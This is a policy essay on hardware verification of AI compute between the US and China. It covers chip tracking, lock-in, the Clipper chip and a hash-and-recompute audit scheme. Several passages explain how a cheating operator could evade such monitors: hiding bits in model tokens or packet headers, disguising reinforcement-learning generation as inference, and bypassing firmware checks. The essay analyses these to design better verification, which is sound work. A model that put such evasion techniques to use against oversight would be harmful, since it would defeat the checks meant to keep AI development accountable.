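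- **A change in American policy.** Fear of tracking should ease if Congress drops location checks. Industrial policy should continue regardless.
- **An offer of inspection.** If Nvidia let Chinese engineers examine the firmware and the system that issues keys, a frightened regulator would have reason to accept. One that wanted leverage might keep asking for more.
- **Internal guidance.** Documents telling companies how to isolate American chips from networks would suggest real concern about security. Quotas for buying Chinese chips would point to industrial policy.

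The record since 2025 leans towards industrial policy, rather than tracking, as Beijing's main concern. The first H200s arrived in August 2026, after the Chip Security Act had gained ground in Congress through the first half of the year. If tracking were Beijing's main worry, imports should have become harder as the bill advanced. In July the Chinese embassy condemned the defence bill's chip provisions, but its remarks quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) were about damage to supply chains and didn't mention tracking. Nvidia halted H200 shipments in November but gave no reason, so the halt doesn't help to settle the matter.

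The affair also did not stop the two governments from talking. Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue less than a year after the summons. In the earlier worked example, preparation did net harm only if it cut the chance of a political opening by more than a third. No harm that large is visible here, though nobody can know whether the talks would have gone further without the tracking bills.

### Buyers outside China

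Third countries have more to fear from dependence than China does, because most have no Huawei of their own.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* treats the H20 dispute as an early sign of how buyers might react to built-in controls. The American think tank expects governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to look for suppliers that seem more neutral. It also cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or dropped plans to buy the F-35 fighter, partly because they worried about American control through its software. Rising costs also influenced these decisions, so they don't show how many sales a seller would lose over software worries alone.

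CSIS gives no example of a country that has rejected American AI chips because of tracking. Buyers also have few alternatives. According to Rhodium Group, mid-2025 estimates of Huawei's AI chip output for that year ranged from 200,000 to 700,000 or more, while Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips. American officials had warned that using Huawei's chips could break US export rules. A country that distrusts Nvidia might therefore keep buying from it while funding local alternatives that take years to mature.

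Some companies would welcome tracking if it brought them chips, as the sales executive Richard Rudometkin said his own would. Buyers facing a ban may prefer a location check, but buyers who already had free access would see it only as a new burden.

Proposals made in the name of AI safety could increase these worries. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments will lose the ability to restrain advanced AI if chips become too hard to track. It recommends stronger export enforcement and always-on location mechanisms that require a chip to prove where it is in order to function. It also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and letting them rent computing power from large data centres instead. A small country that followed this advice would own no advanced chips and would depend on a foreign cloud company as well as a foreign chipmaker.

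The same proposal makes it hard for Beijing to separate verification from export control. It aims to keep a future agreement possible and draws on much of the research that treaty designers use. But its first practical step is to find AI chips at home and abroad and stop their spread. A Chinese official could reasonably read it as a plan to contain China that might later become a plan to cooperate.

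### Did American rules create "ITAR-free" satellites?

Opponents of chip tracking often cite the export rules for satellites. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting American weapons, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the change, now argues in Townhall that it led foreign manufacturers to build "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts. He expects the chip bills to have the same effect on AI chips.

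The history partly supports him. The European company now called Thales Alenia Space did sell satellites under that label, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. The rules would have prevented those launches if the satellites had contained American parts. In a 2007 survey by the US Commerce Department and the Air Force, American space companies reported losing foreign sales because of the rules. In 2013 Congress allowed the government to loosen them.

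It is harder to say how much business American companies lost because of the rules. Companies that lose a sale have an interest in blaming regulation, and a survey can't show whether they would have won it otherwise. The American share of the market fell while the telecoms crash was reducing orders and experienced European manufacturers were competing hard. The ITAR-free design was also hard to keep free of American technology. Thales Alenia Space gave it up in 2013, after it emerged that an American supplier had wrongly classified some of the parts.

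The comparison with location checks is loose too. ITAR required permission to export even small components, which caused delays and legal risk, and it kept satellites off cheap Chinese rockets. A location check doesn't by itself delay a sale or stop the customer from using the chip. The new licence requirement for countries such as Malaysia is more like ITAR.

The satellite case is decent evidence that slow and uncertain permission can push some customers towards other suppliers when good ones exist. It offers little evidence on whether customers would leave over a check that ran in the background. A check that could also disable the chip would make the two cases more alike, because the buyer would again need a foreign government's continuing permission.

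### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

Iraq is a much stronger precedent for distrust, because governments did use inspections there to gather intelligence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The commission relied heavily on experts lent by governments, which continued to pay them. Iraq repeatedly accused it of spying.

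UNSCOM needed secret information because Iraq was hiding documents and equipment from it. From the mid-1990s its inspectors, with technical help from several governments, listened in on Iraqi communications to learn how the concealment worked. Such an operation could serve the commission's mandate and also give those governments information for their own purposes.

In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had done that. Officials in Washington acknowledged, mostly anonymously, that American spies had worked on the inspection teams. In March, the *Washington Post* reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without telling the commission, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

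The US government admitted only part of what Iraq alleged. The State Department said American help had supported the commission's work and denied that the help was meant to undermine the Iraqi government. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for any country. The admissions show that intelligence officers used the inspections as cover, but not how far the American operation went beyond the search for weapons.

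The inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them back in. So the revelations did not end the inspections, though they made it harder to argue that Iraq should readmit the same organisation. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

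UNMOVIC changed the staffing by making its inspectors UN employees, who were paid by the UN and owed it their loyalty under the UN Charter. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from national intelligence agencies but would not give them inspection results in return. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, almost four years after the last ones had left. The new rules came too late to prevent the invasion by the United States and its allies, which began the following March while Blix was still asking for more time.

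The AI case differs in important ways, since Iraq had lost a war and accepted inspections under threat, whereas China and the United States would each have to agree freely. But the hidden listening equipment is uncomfortably close to what a critic of chip monitoring would fear. Iraq had accepted the cameras, which were legitimate, and the spies hid their equipment in the channel that carried the pictures.

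UNSCOM also gives supporters of early building an argument. The commission depended on intelligence agencies partly because it lacked the people and equipment to do the work itself. An international body with its own instruments that both sides had tested beforehand would rely less on those agencies. This is a reason to prepare jointly owned tools early, but not to install tools that one country controls.

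### What Chinese officials and scholars say about verification

Building verification tools early would do little for a deal with Beijing if it rejected all checking of AI. Chinese officials' public statements are more encouraging, though they do not offer to accept checks. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, President Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and other statements in which officials support global rules and institutions.

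None of the statements MIRI collected offers to let another country check China's compliance. Because MIRI was looking for signs of willingness, the absence of such an offer is significant. Xi's words fit each government monitoring inside its own borders at least as well as verification between rivals.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that scientists should build the technical means of verification now, while trust is scarce, because Cold War arms control did not wait for trust. Dong rejects the common advice that the two countries should rebuild trust before they cooperate. Both sides would design the system together, and it would include tests that outsiders can repeat, records that reveal tampering, and cryptographic proofs that expose neither a model's weights nor its data.

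Dong also explains why Beijing might resist tools from Washington. In Dong's view, American terms such as "responsible scaling" have also served as industrial policy and given export controls "a respectable name". When the same words describe a real danger and justify shutting out a competitor, outsiders struggle to tell which purpose they serve. This is a strong objection to unilateral tracking, though Dong supports early building.

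Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favours reciprocal exchanges on safety incidents and ways of testing models, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance systems that the United States defines alone. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which translates these remarks, stresses that such views are not official policy. The Fudan article on the Xi-Trump meeting makes a similar argument about chips, saying that accepting unilateral American tests would recognise Washington's authority over the supply chain.

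At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, called on governments to fund verification research. According to MIRI, Yao helps lead China's AI safety institute, so such research has support close to official circles.

These scholars distinguish checks that both sides agree on from checks that one side imposes. But Dong writes mainly about testing models and recording what they do, which is less intrusive than counting a rival's chips or limiting its training runs. Support for jointly run tests may not extend to a device inside every Chinese AI chip.

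Distrust has spread beyond chips. Xiao (2026) records in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Washington has restricted Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power equipment on cybersecurity grounds. China's vulnerability database described a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. The H20 summons therefore looks less like a peculiarly Chinese reaction. Both governments suspect equipment that the other side could reach remotely, and the United States would hardly welcome Huawei chips that reported their location to Beijing.

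Xiao Qian, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Dong, thinks the main obstacles to cooperation are political and advises both governments not to introduce new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington introduced new ones just before the Shenzhen meeting in November. Trump and Xi still reached an understanding there, which suggests that the two leaders can tolerate a good deal of mutual suspicion when they want a result.

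### Can visible preparation reassure?

Preparing openly could also reduce distrust, because a state shows something about its intentions when it accepts checks on itself. Suppose that letting a rival's instruments into some data centres would do 1 unit of harm to an honest state, through lost secrecy and inconvenience, but 10 units to a state with a secret training programme, because the instruments might expose the programme. If either state would gain 5 units from reassuring its rival, only the honest state will admit the instruments, so the rival can learn something from the choice.

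Requiring trackers on exported chips sends no such signal. The burden is about the same for an honest exporter and a cheating one, since neither has to reveal anything about its own data centres. Nvidia's monitoring requirement applies only outside the United States, so Beijing can learn nothing from it about American intentions on AI.

The Cold War offers a good example of preparation that built trust. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while their governments were still far apart on a test ban. Two years later, American and Soviet government scientists measured explosions at each other's sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The two governments then signed a new verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which had awaited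 ratification since 1974 and entered into force in 1990.

The experiment was joint and reciprocal, and both sides could see the equipment. But relations were already improving quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to show openness, so the experiment may have done more to confirm a political change than to cause one.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to hardware verification for AI is persuading states and chipmakers to adopt it, and that technical feasibility matters less. It suggests that development banks and international funds subsidise AI chips with verification functions for uses such as national health systems. Chipmakers might also prefer a single international standard to different rules in every market.

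A subsidy could attract buyers who still distrust the chips. A health ministry, for example, might worry about who could read the chips' reports. The proposal would reassure buyers more if they could examine the mechanism, if they could leave the scheme without losing their chips, and if American hospitals used the same hardware.

The order of events also matters. If Washington had first put location checks on chips in its own government data centres, published the code and invited Chinese scientists to attack the system, the CAC would have found it harder to present tracking as a weapon against China. It might still have summoned Nvidia, because it wants to promote Chinese chips.

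## Would early designs lock in their flaws?

A few million chips already running in data centres are harder to change than government policy. Beijing, for example, discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and let in the first H200s a year later. If states put verification mechanisms into hardware early and the design proved poor, they might have to rely on it for years, a problem known as lock-in.

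### How a design gets stuck

A technology can stay in use even when better ones are available. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on AI risk, attributes this lock-in mainly to sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others, and adds that small chance events can also cause it. Chips also take years to replace. Suppose engineers settle a mechanism's design in 2027. The chipmaker takes two years to bring the chip to market and sells it for two more, and customers run the last ones for five years. A mistake in the design would still be in use in 2036.

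Replacing deployed chips would be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia's sales have grown a great deal since 2023.

Fast growth in chip sales helps in one way, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. If sales doubled every year and chips lasted five years, the latest year's chips would be about 52% of those in use, compared with 20% if sales stayed level. Chips with a corrected design could therefore be the majority within a year. But the old chips would still work, and a verifier could not ignore them. Four million of them, each running at 10^15 operations a second, could perform about 10^28 operations in a 30-day month, a thousand times a training cap of 10^25.

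Standards make a design harder to replace because chipmakers, testing laboratories, cloud companies and regulators all adapt to them, and anyone who switches alone loses compatibility with the rest. Petrie and colleagues say there is no suitable standard yet for protecting AI chips against tampering, and they want governments to support one. They also observe that frameworks set up early can shape a technology for decades. They give this as a reason to begin, but it also means that flaws in an early framework could last just as long.

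The Chip Security Act could add a legal form of lock-in through its wording as well as its deadlines. The March 2026 text quoted by Rehman calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", and an August 2025 amendment published by the House Rules Committee used almost the same words. This ties the main requirement to whatever works on the day of enactment, which favours existing tools, although the drafters probably wanted to stop Commerce from demanding technology that didn't exist. A better method invented six months later might have to wait for the study of further mechanisms. Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would start an assessment of possible mechanisms on the day the Act becomes law.

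Commerce would still have some freedom, because the bill also allows audits. Audits add nothing to the chip, so Commerce could easily drop them later.

### Flaws in security and flaws in aim

A verification mechanism can fail because somebody breaks it. It can also work perfectly and measure something that has stopped mattering.

Security flaws are common in this kind of hardware. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects secret keys, despite its high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. In 2025 researchers used physical attacks to defeat the protections of current confidential-computing hardware. Such attacks matter more to a treaty verifier than to a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, because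 the state under suspicion controls the building.

Some devices have become more secure. Breaking into an iPhone's startup protections was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years old. AI chipmakers have less reason than Apple to put that much effort into security, since extra security can slow a chip or delay its release. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair, though they allow that existing ones might be secure enough.

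Thresholds for training computation show how what a tool is designed to measure can become outdated. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations needs extra oversight. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26. When officials chose these numbers, larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models, so computation seemed a reasonable stand-in for danger.

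Since 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a large number of problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the computation, and on the chips this looks like inference. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses:

- 8 × 10^24 operations for the original training;
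- 5 × 10^24 for generating attempts;
- 1 × 10^24 for adjusting the model afterwards.

The total is 1.4 × 10^25, over a cap of 10^25. But a tool that recognised training by the heavy exchange of gradients would count only 9 × 10^24 and pass the model. Compute accounting might also miss the excess, because the owner could truthfully declare that the chips had been running a finished model, and the verifier would treat that work as explained and subtract it.

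Clusters reserved for inference have a similar weakness. Slow outside connections stop such a cluster from exchanging gradients, but it could still generate attempts at training tasks and send them as text to a smaller cluster that does the training. The inference cluster would need updated copies of the model from time to time, which a careful monitor might notice.

A cap on training also doesn't limit how much computation a model uses after release. Two companies could train identical models below the cap, and one could then let its model work a thousand times longer on each question. Better training methods also make the cap less effective over time. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years 10^25 operations would be enough to train a model that had once needed 8 × 10^25.

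Baker and colleagues point out that even a verifier who could prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations would need a separate argument that the limit reduced the danger. That argument can go out of date while the device keeps working. A researcher who breaks a chip can demonstrate the break, which gives governments something to fix. But the device still shows compliance when the cap is outdated, and a government whose companies benefit from it has little reason to complain.

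The EU's compute threshold is easy to change, because the European Commission can amend it without a new law. But hardware that only counts operations can't show what kind of work they were for, so a government that later wanted to regulate reinforcement learning separately would need different hardware or another source of evidence.

### The Clipper chip

The best-known attempt to standardise a government control in a chip was the Clipper chip. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt phone calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, built around the Clipper chip, that would let the government decrypt calls. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government persuaded AT&T to switch partly by agreeing to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which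 cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model, and the government announced the new system in April 1993.

Clipper used key escrow, in which the government keeps a copy of the keys. Each call had its own encryption key. Before the two phones could talk, the chip had to send a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, made up of:

- the chip's 32-bit serial number;
- the 80-bit key for the call, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip;
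- a 16-bit checksum, a short code for detecting changes to the field.

The chip encrypted the whole field with a key common to all Clipper devices. Investigators who intercepted a call could unlock the field, read the serial number and take it to two agencies that each held half of the chip's unique key. With both halves they could recover the key for the call. To stop people from omitting or altering the field, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted a valid one.

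Matt Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA gave him samples of a related device and agreed that he could publish what he found. The design was classified, so he could only send data to the chip and observe how it responded. Most of the obvious tricks failed. The chip rejected a field if a single bit had been altered or if the field had been copied from an earlier call.

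But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unique key, so it could check only the field's checksum, not whether the field really contained the key for the call. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random field would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user could keep trying random fields until one passed, then make a strongly encrypted call while investigators recovered only nonsense. At ten tries a second, finding one that passed would take a little under two hours on average. A 32-bit checksum would have raised that to about 14 years.

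*Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made the design an official standard for government use on 9 February 1994, about two months before Blaze wrote his paper. After the *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page, NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. It also stressed that private companies could choose whether to use it. Hardly any did, and AT&T was the only company to make a full product. The government tried other forms of key escrow for several years and gave up by the end of the decade.

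Clipper is good evidence against approving a standard before outsiders have attacked the design. One researcher with a sample device found a basic weakness that the NSA had missed or accepted. The weakness would also have been hard to correct, because the serial number, the encrypted key and the checksum filled all 128 bits. A longer checksum would have needed a new format, which phones already sold probably couldn't have read.

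Clipper is weaker evidence about lock-in because it never became established. Blaze found the flaw before many people had bought the phones, and he thinks key escrow would probably have failed even without it. The store of keys would have been a tempting target for spies, and users could increasingly get cheap encryption software instead of paying for a special chip. NIST withdrew the standard in October 2015, years after it had become irrelevant.

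Buyers could also refuse Clipper, but they might not be able to refuse a mechanism in AI chips. If Congress required it in every exported chip, or Nvidia put it in all of them, a customer who wanted the best hardware would have to take it. The mechanism could then spread widely before anyone found a flaw like Clipper's 16-bit checksum.

Nvidia's 2025 statement against kill switches cited Clipper and called built-in controls "permanent flaws" and a gift to hackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Clipper is better evidence for the permanence of flaws than for the danger from hackers. Blaze's trick let users escape the government's control while their devices appeared to comply, but it didn't expose anyone's calls. That is closer to what a state cheating on an AI agreement would want.

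Mobile phones offer a clearer case of lock-in. Engineers designed the encryption for second-generation (2G) phones in the late 1980s, and by 2000 cryptographers had published attacks that an ordinary computer could run. Networks kept supporting it because millions of existing phones needed it to connect. In 2013 more than 80% of mobile phones worldwide still used weak encryption or none for at least some calls.

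### What updates can and cannot fix

Designers usually answer the worry about lock-in with updatable firmware, which is central to the flexHEG design. Petrie and colleagues want states to be able to change flexHEG's rules as AI develops, without negotiating a new treaty for each problem. In the reinforcement learning example, an update might make the chip count the model's attempts as part of training.

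Updates can't change code in read-only memory, which includes the startup code that checks whether the firmware carries an approved signature. If that check has a flaw, a cheat could load its own firmware, and the chip might go on reporting that it had installed every official update. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that updating to keep up with changes in AI could be expensive and slow, though they hope AI programming tools will reduce the cost.

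The harder problem is that the signature that authorizes a fix can also authorize a new rule. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys chips that report only how much computing they do. Six months later, an update makes them report which customers used them. If the code were public, the company could read the change before installing it. But if the chips stopped working without the update, as flexHEG chips could, the company would have to accept the new rule or lose the use of its chips. Updatable firmware therefore reduces the risk of being stuck with a flawed design but increases the risk that one party will change the rules for the worse.

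How serious that risk is depends on who signs. The chipmaker normally does so at present. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that authority to a verifier by revoking the chipmaker's key, and Petrie and colleagues would let a group of states share it. But sharing it slows repairs. Suppose five states hold keys and each has an 80% chance of approving a genuine fix within a month, independently of the others.

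| Signatures needed | Chance that the fix passes within a month | States that could impose a new rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five of five | 33% | All five together |
| Four of five | 74% | Any four |
| Three of five | 94% | Any three |

The real chances would not be independent, and they could be much lower when a fix mattered most, because a state using a flaw to cheat would have a strong reason to delay the repair.

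One possible protection is to grant some permissions that no update can revoke. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among possible baseline rules. Hospitals could then run ordinary software no matter what the signers later decided. The danger of this deliberate lock-in is that if somebody found a way to disguise forbidden training as a permitted workload, the signers couldn't close the gap.

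Supporters also see some lock-in as an advantage. If changing the rules required several states' signatures, even the most powerful state couldn't easily abandon them alone, which might reassure smaller countries. Petrie and colleagues note that a country able to make its own chips could still leave gradually, by producing new ones without the mechanism.

Making a design more secure tends to mean building it into silicon, where nobody can correct it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks into each future chip. The same team had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch because it would be the fastest to deploy, but now favours the hardware version because a skilled attacker might defeat firmware at a single point. The new design would probably be harder to break, but it would also be harder to change if its aim were wrong.

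### Would export tools become the default?

Waiting also risks lock-in. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that chips sold today without a way to prove what they are will remain in use for years, so a large share of the world's computing would be outside any hardware-based scheme during the transition. Each year without a usable design adds to that share.

Tools built for export control are also spreading now, partly because of Nvidia's tracking requirement. Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up one aim of the pending bills by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Eastland. Cloud companies will train staff on these tools, auditors will learn to read their reports, and officials will write rules that assume their use. If an AI agreement then suddenly became possible, negotiators might adopt the system already running, even though its designers meant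 it only to catch smugglers.

Petrie and colleagues describe a path much like this and regard it as promising. American export rules and commercial demand for security would fund early versions. Governments would then require them in data centres abroad, and after a serious incident states might extend their use to the leading AI companies. The researchers concede that the system would not be entirely trustworthy, because no international body would have overseen how the chips were made. States would use it as a stopgap while they examined the design, took samples apart and drafted a replacement.

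The plan relies on the stopgap eventually being replaced. But by then the stopgap would have users, suppliers and trained inspectors, and the great powers would have to agree on something better while their attention was on the incident. The plan also depends on American policy. Petrie and colleagues pointed to the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules issued in January 2025, as a source of demand for secure chips, but the US government withdrew it in May, a month after their report.

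This is a good argument for having an alternative ready, with a published design and a tested way for two countries to create keys together, but a weaker argument for installing it. Beijing could reasonably treat the alternative as another American export control if engineers promoted it through the Commerce Department's study of further mechanisms, even though that is where it could influence real chips soonest.

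### How easily could each step be undone?

| What gets built | How to undo it | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory research | Stop the work | Published designs that anyone can use |
| Removable data-centre equipment | Unplug it and take it away | Data that has already left the building |
| Firmware | Install a new version, if the signer approves one | Flaws in the startup code and the hardware |
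| Silicon | Replace the chip | The mechanism, for as long as the old chip stays in use |

Research is the easiest to stop, though it can't be completely undone. A government that wanted to disable foreign chips could borrow from a published design for licensing them, whatever its inventors intended.

Engineers could add removable equipment, such as power sensors and network taps, to existing data centres, which is a large advantage over new chips. Precise measurements might take one device per chip, so millions would have to be made and installed. Baker and colleagues suggest that one per server rack might be enough if the verifier accepted a larger margin of error. Even one device per chip would cost far less than replacing the chips. If each device cost $1,000, an invented figure, equipping four million chips would cost $4 billion, a thirtieth of the $120 billion needed to replace them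 with new H100s. The strongest network taps would be much harder to remove than other equipment of this kind, because they would need redesigned hardware right next to the chip.

Firmware is easier to change than silicon, but a customer who dislikes a rule added by a firmware update may be unable to go back to the version that came with the chip. Chipmakers often block older versions because an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with known security holes.

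Baker and colleagues suggest starting with methods closer to ready and improving the chips over a longer period. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no hardware, so a state could change or end them without replacing anything. Some changes to silicon, however, have to begin years ahead to be useful. The safest functions to build in early are those almost any agreement would need, such as well-protected keys and a sound startup check. The definition of a forbidden training run can be left to software. Commercial customers want the same protections, so the work would still be useful if no agreement came. But well-protected keys would also make a licensing scheme harder to escape, so a buyer who feared remote disabling might prefer chips with weaker security.

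## Can narrow, privacy-preserving designs remove the risks?

Some researchers hope to avoid the choice between weak security and dangerous tools by limiting what a mechanism can learn or do. The parties agree on a claim and the tool checks only that claim. Everything else, including model weights, training data, customer data and unrelated details of the data centre, stays private. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls this structured transparency. The verifier might learn only that a cluster is running finished models, or that the model in use is one that passed certain tests. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, collects a stream of data from which an observer could infer things that nobody agreed to share.

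Even a narrow question can reveal a lot if the verifier can repeat it with new thresholds. Knowing whether a training run used fewer than 10^25 operations reveals little. But by choosing each new threshold well, the verifier could halve the possible range with every answer, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. So the parties have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier can ask them.

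### How hash and recompute works

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how two hostile states could check the work in each other's existing data centres without trusting each other's chips. The paper is a working draft from MIRI that invites corrections, and nobody has built the whole system.

The scheme relies on hashes, which are short codes that identify data without revealing it. The same data always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a different one. The check has six steps:

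1. **Copy.** Network taps copy the traffic on every cable between the cluster and the outside world.
2. **Hash.** The taps cut the traffic into segments and compute a hash of each.
3. **Send.** Only the hashes go to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, and the operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. **Store.** The operator keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it.
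5. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator takes the matching data to an isolated audit room in the same building.
6. **Re-run.** Computers supplied by each side, and ideally by a third party, repeat the computations and check the results against the rules. They release a verdict only if they agree.

The splitters matter because they have no electronics. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine with a microscope. Chips are much harder to trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides would accept, and Cankaya says they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. So this scheme lets each side rely on its own computers and watch what the other side's computers send out.

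A tap built by the verifier could also leak secrets through hidden signals, such as the exact timing of its hashes. To prevent this, the operator's own equipment receives the hashes and forwards them at fixed or random times. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator hasn't altered them.

The audit room has a similar protection against faked re-runs. Checking a large model takes powerful AI chips, which may have hidden flaws. The verifier's small, trusted computer therefore sends those chips the inputs but not the output the operator claims to have produced, so a compromised chip can't copy the expected answer.

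### The odds of catching a cheat

Re-running everything would need as much computing as the original work, so the verifier takes a random sample. Suppose it checks 1% of the segments and the operator has falsified 300 of them. Each false segment has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 100 false segments the chance falls to about 63%, and with 30 to about 26%.

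By the same formula, if 1% of all segments are false, checking 300 at random also gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the data centre produced 100,000 segments or 100 million. Sampling can therefore detect large-scale cheating with little work, but it is a poor way to find a handful of forbidden computations. It suits rules about large training runs better than rules about, say, a single request for help with a weapon.

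Cankaya also argues that an operator who wants to cheat secretly is easier to deter than an ordinary attacker. A hacker can fail repeatedly and try again, but a state that wants to look compliant can no longer do so once it is caught.

### When honest work doesn't match

All of this assumes that an honest computation gives the same result twice, but AI models often don't. Chips round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

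AI chips may add numbers in a different order depending on which other requests they are handling. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally rated words a model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. A verifier that requires an exact match would therefore accuse honest operators, so it has to tolerate some variation.

A dishonest operator could hide a message within that tolerance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then send out 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, because it assumes the cluster is fully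 busy and the operator controls all the answers. But it means an operator could train a forbidden model in secret and send it out disguised as ordinary conversation.

Variation also weakens the odds above. Suppose a month's traffic makes a million segments, the verifier re-runs 10,000 of them, and an honest segment fails to match once in a thousand times. Honest work would cause about ten mismatches, and 300 false segments would add about three more. An honest operator would show 13 or more mismatches in about one month in five, so the verifier could hardly accuse anyone on that evidence. A comment under the online version of Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* makes the general point that the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any later investigation can prove.

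The best remedy is to remove the variation. Inference can already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software intended to make results identical even when the grouping changes, reportedly with little loss of speed. Operators would have to record details of each computation, such as the software version and the random numbers used, so that the audit computers could repeat it exactly. Then a single mismatch would be worth investigating. Hardware faults would still cause a few mismatches, and Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate them.

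### What the taps would miss

A hash of each packet's contents doesn't cover the packet's header, which holds addresses and other technical details. An operator could hide messages there or in the timing of the packets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues therefore propose a gateway that overwrites the free parts of the headers with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

Whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send messages too. To prevent this, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can steer the result. If the operator picks 0110 and the verifier picks 1010, the gateway writes 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1100.

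Some leaks would remain. An operator could pretend that a chip had failed partway through an answer and use the moment of failure as a signal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Their own test was a software simulation, and the hardware still needs testing.

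A larger gap is that the taps record only what crosses the boundary. A hidden computation whose results stayed inside would leave no trace in the hashes. One proposed defence is to fill a machine's memory with random data and demand samples of it within a time limit. A machine storing a secret model would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group of machines' working memory but hours for their disks, which hold far more. The machines could not do other work in the meantime.

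Training is harder to check than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model, so the taps can surround a small group of chips and record modest traffic. A large training run might need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster links inside it. For now, the scheme looks more useful for checking inference clusters and approved models than a cap on training.

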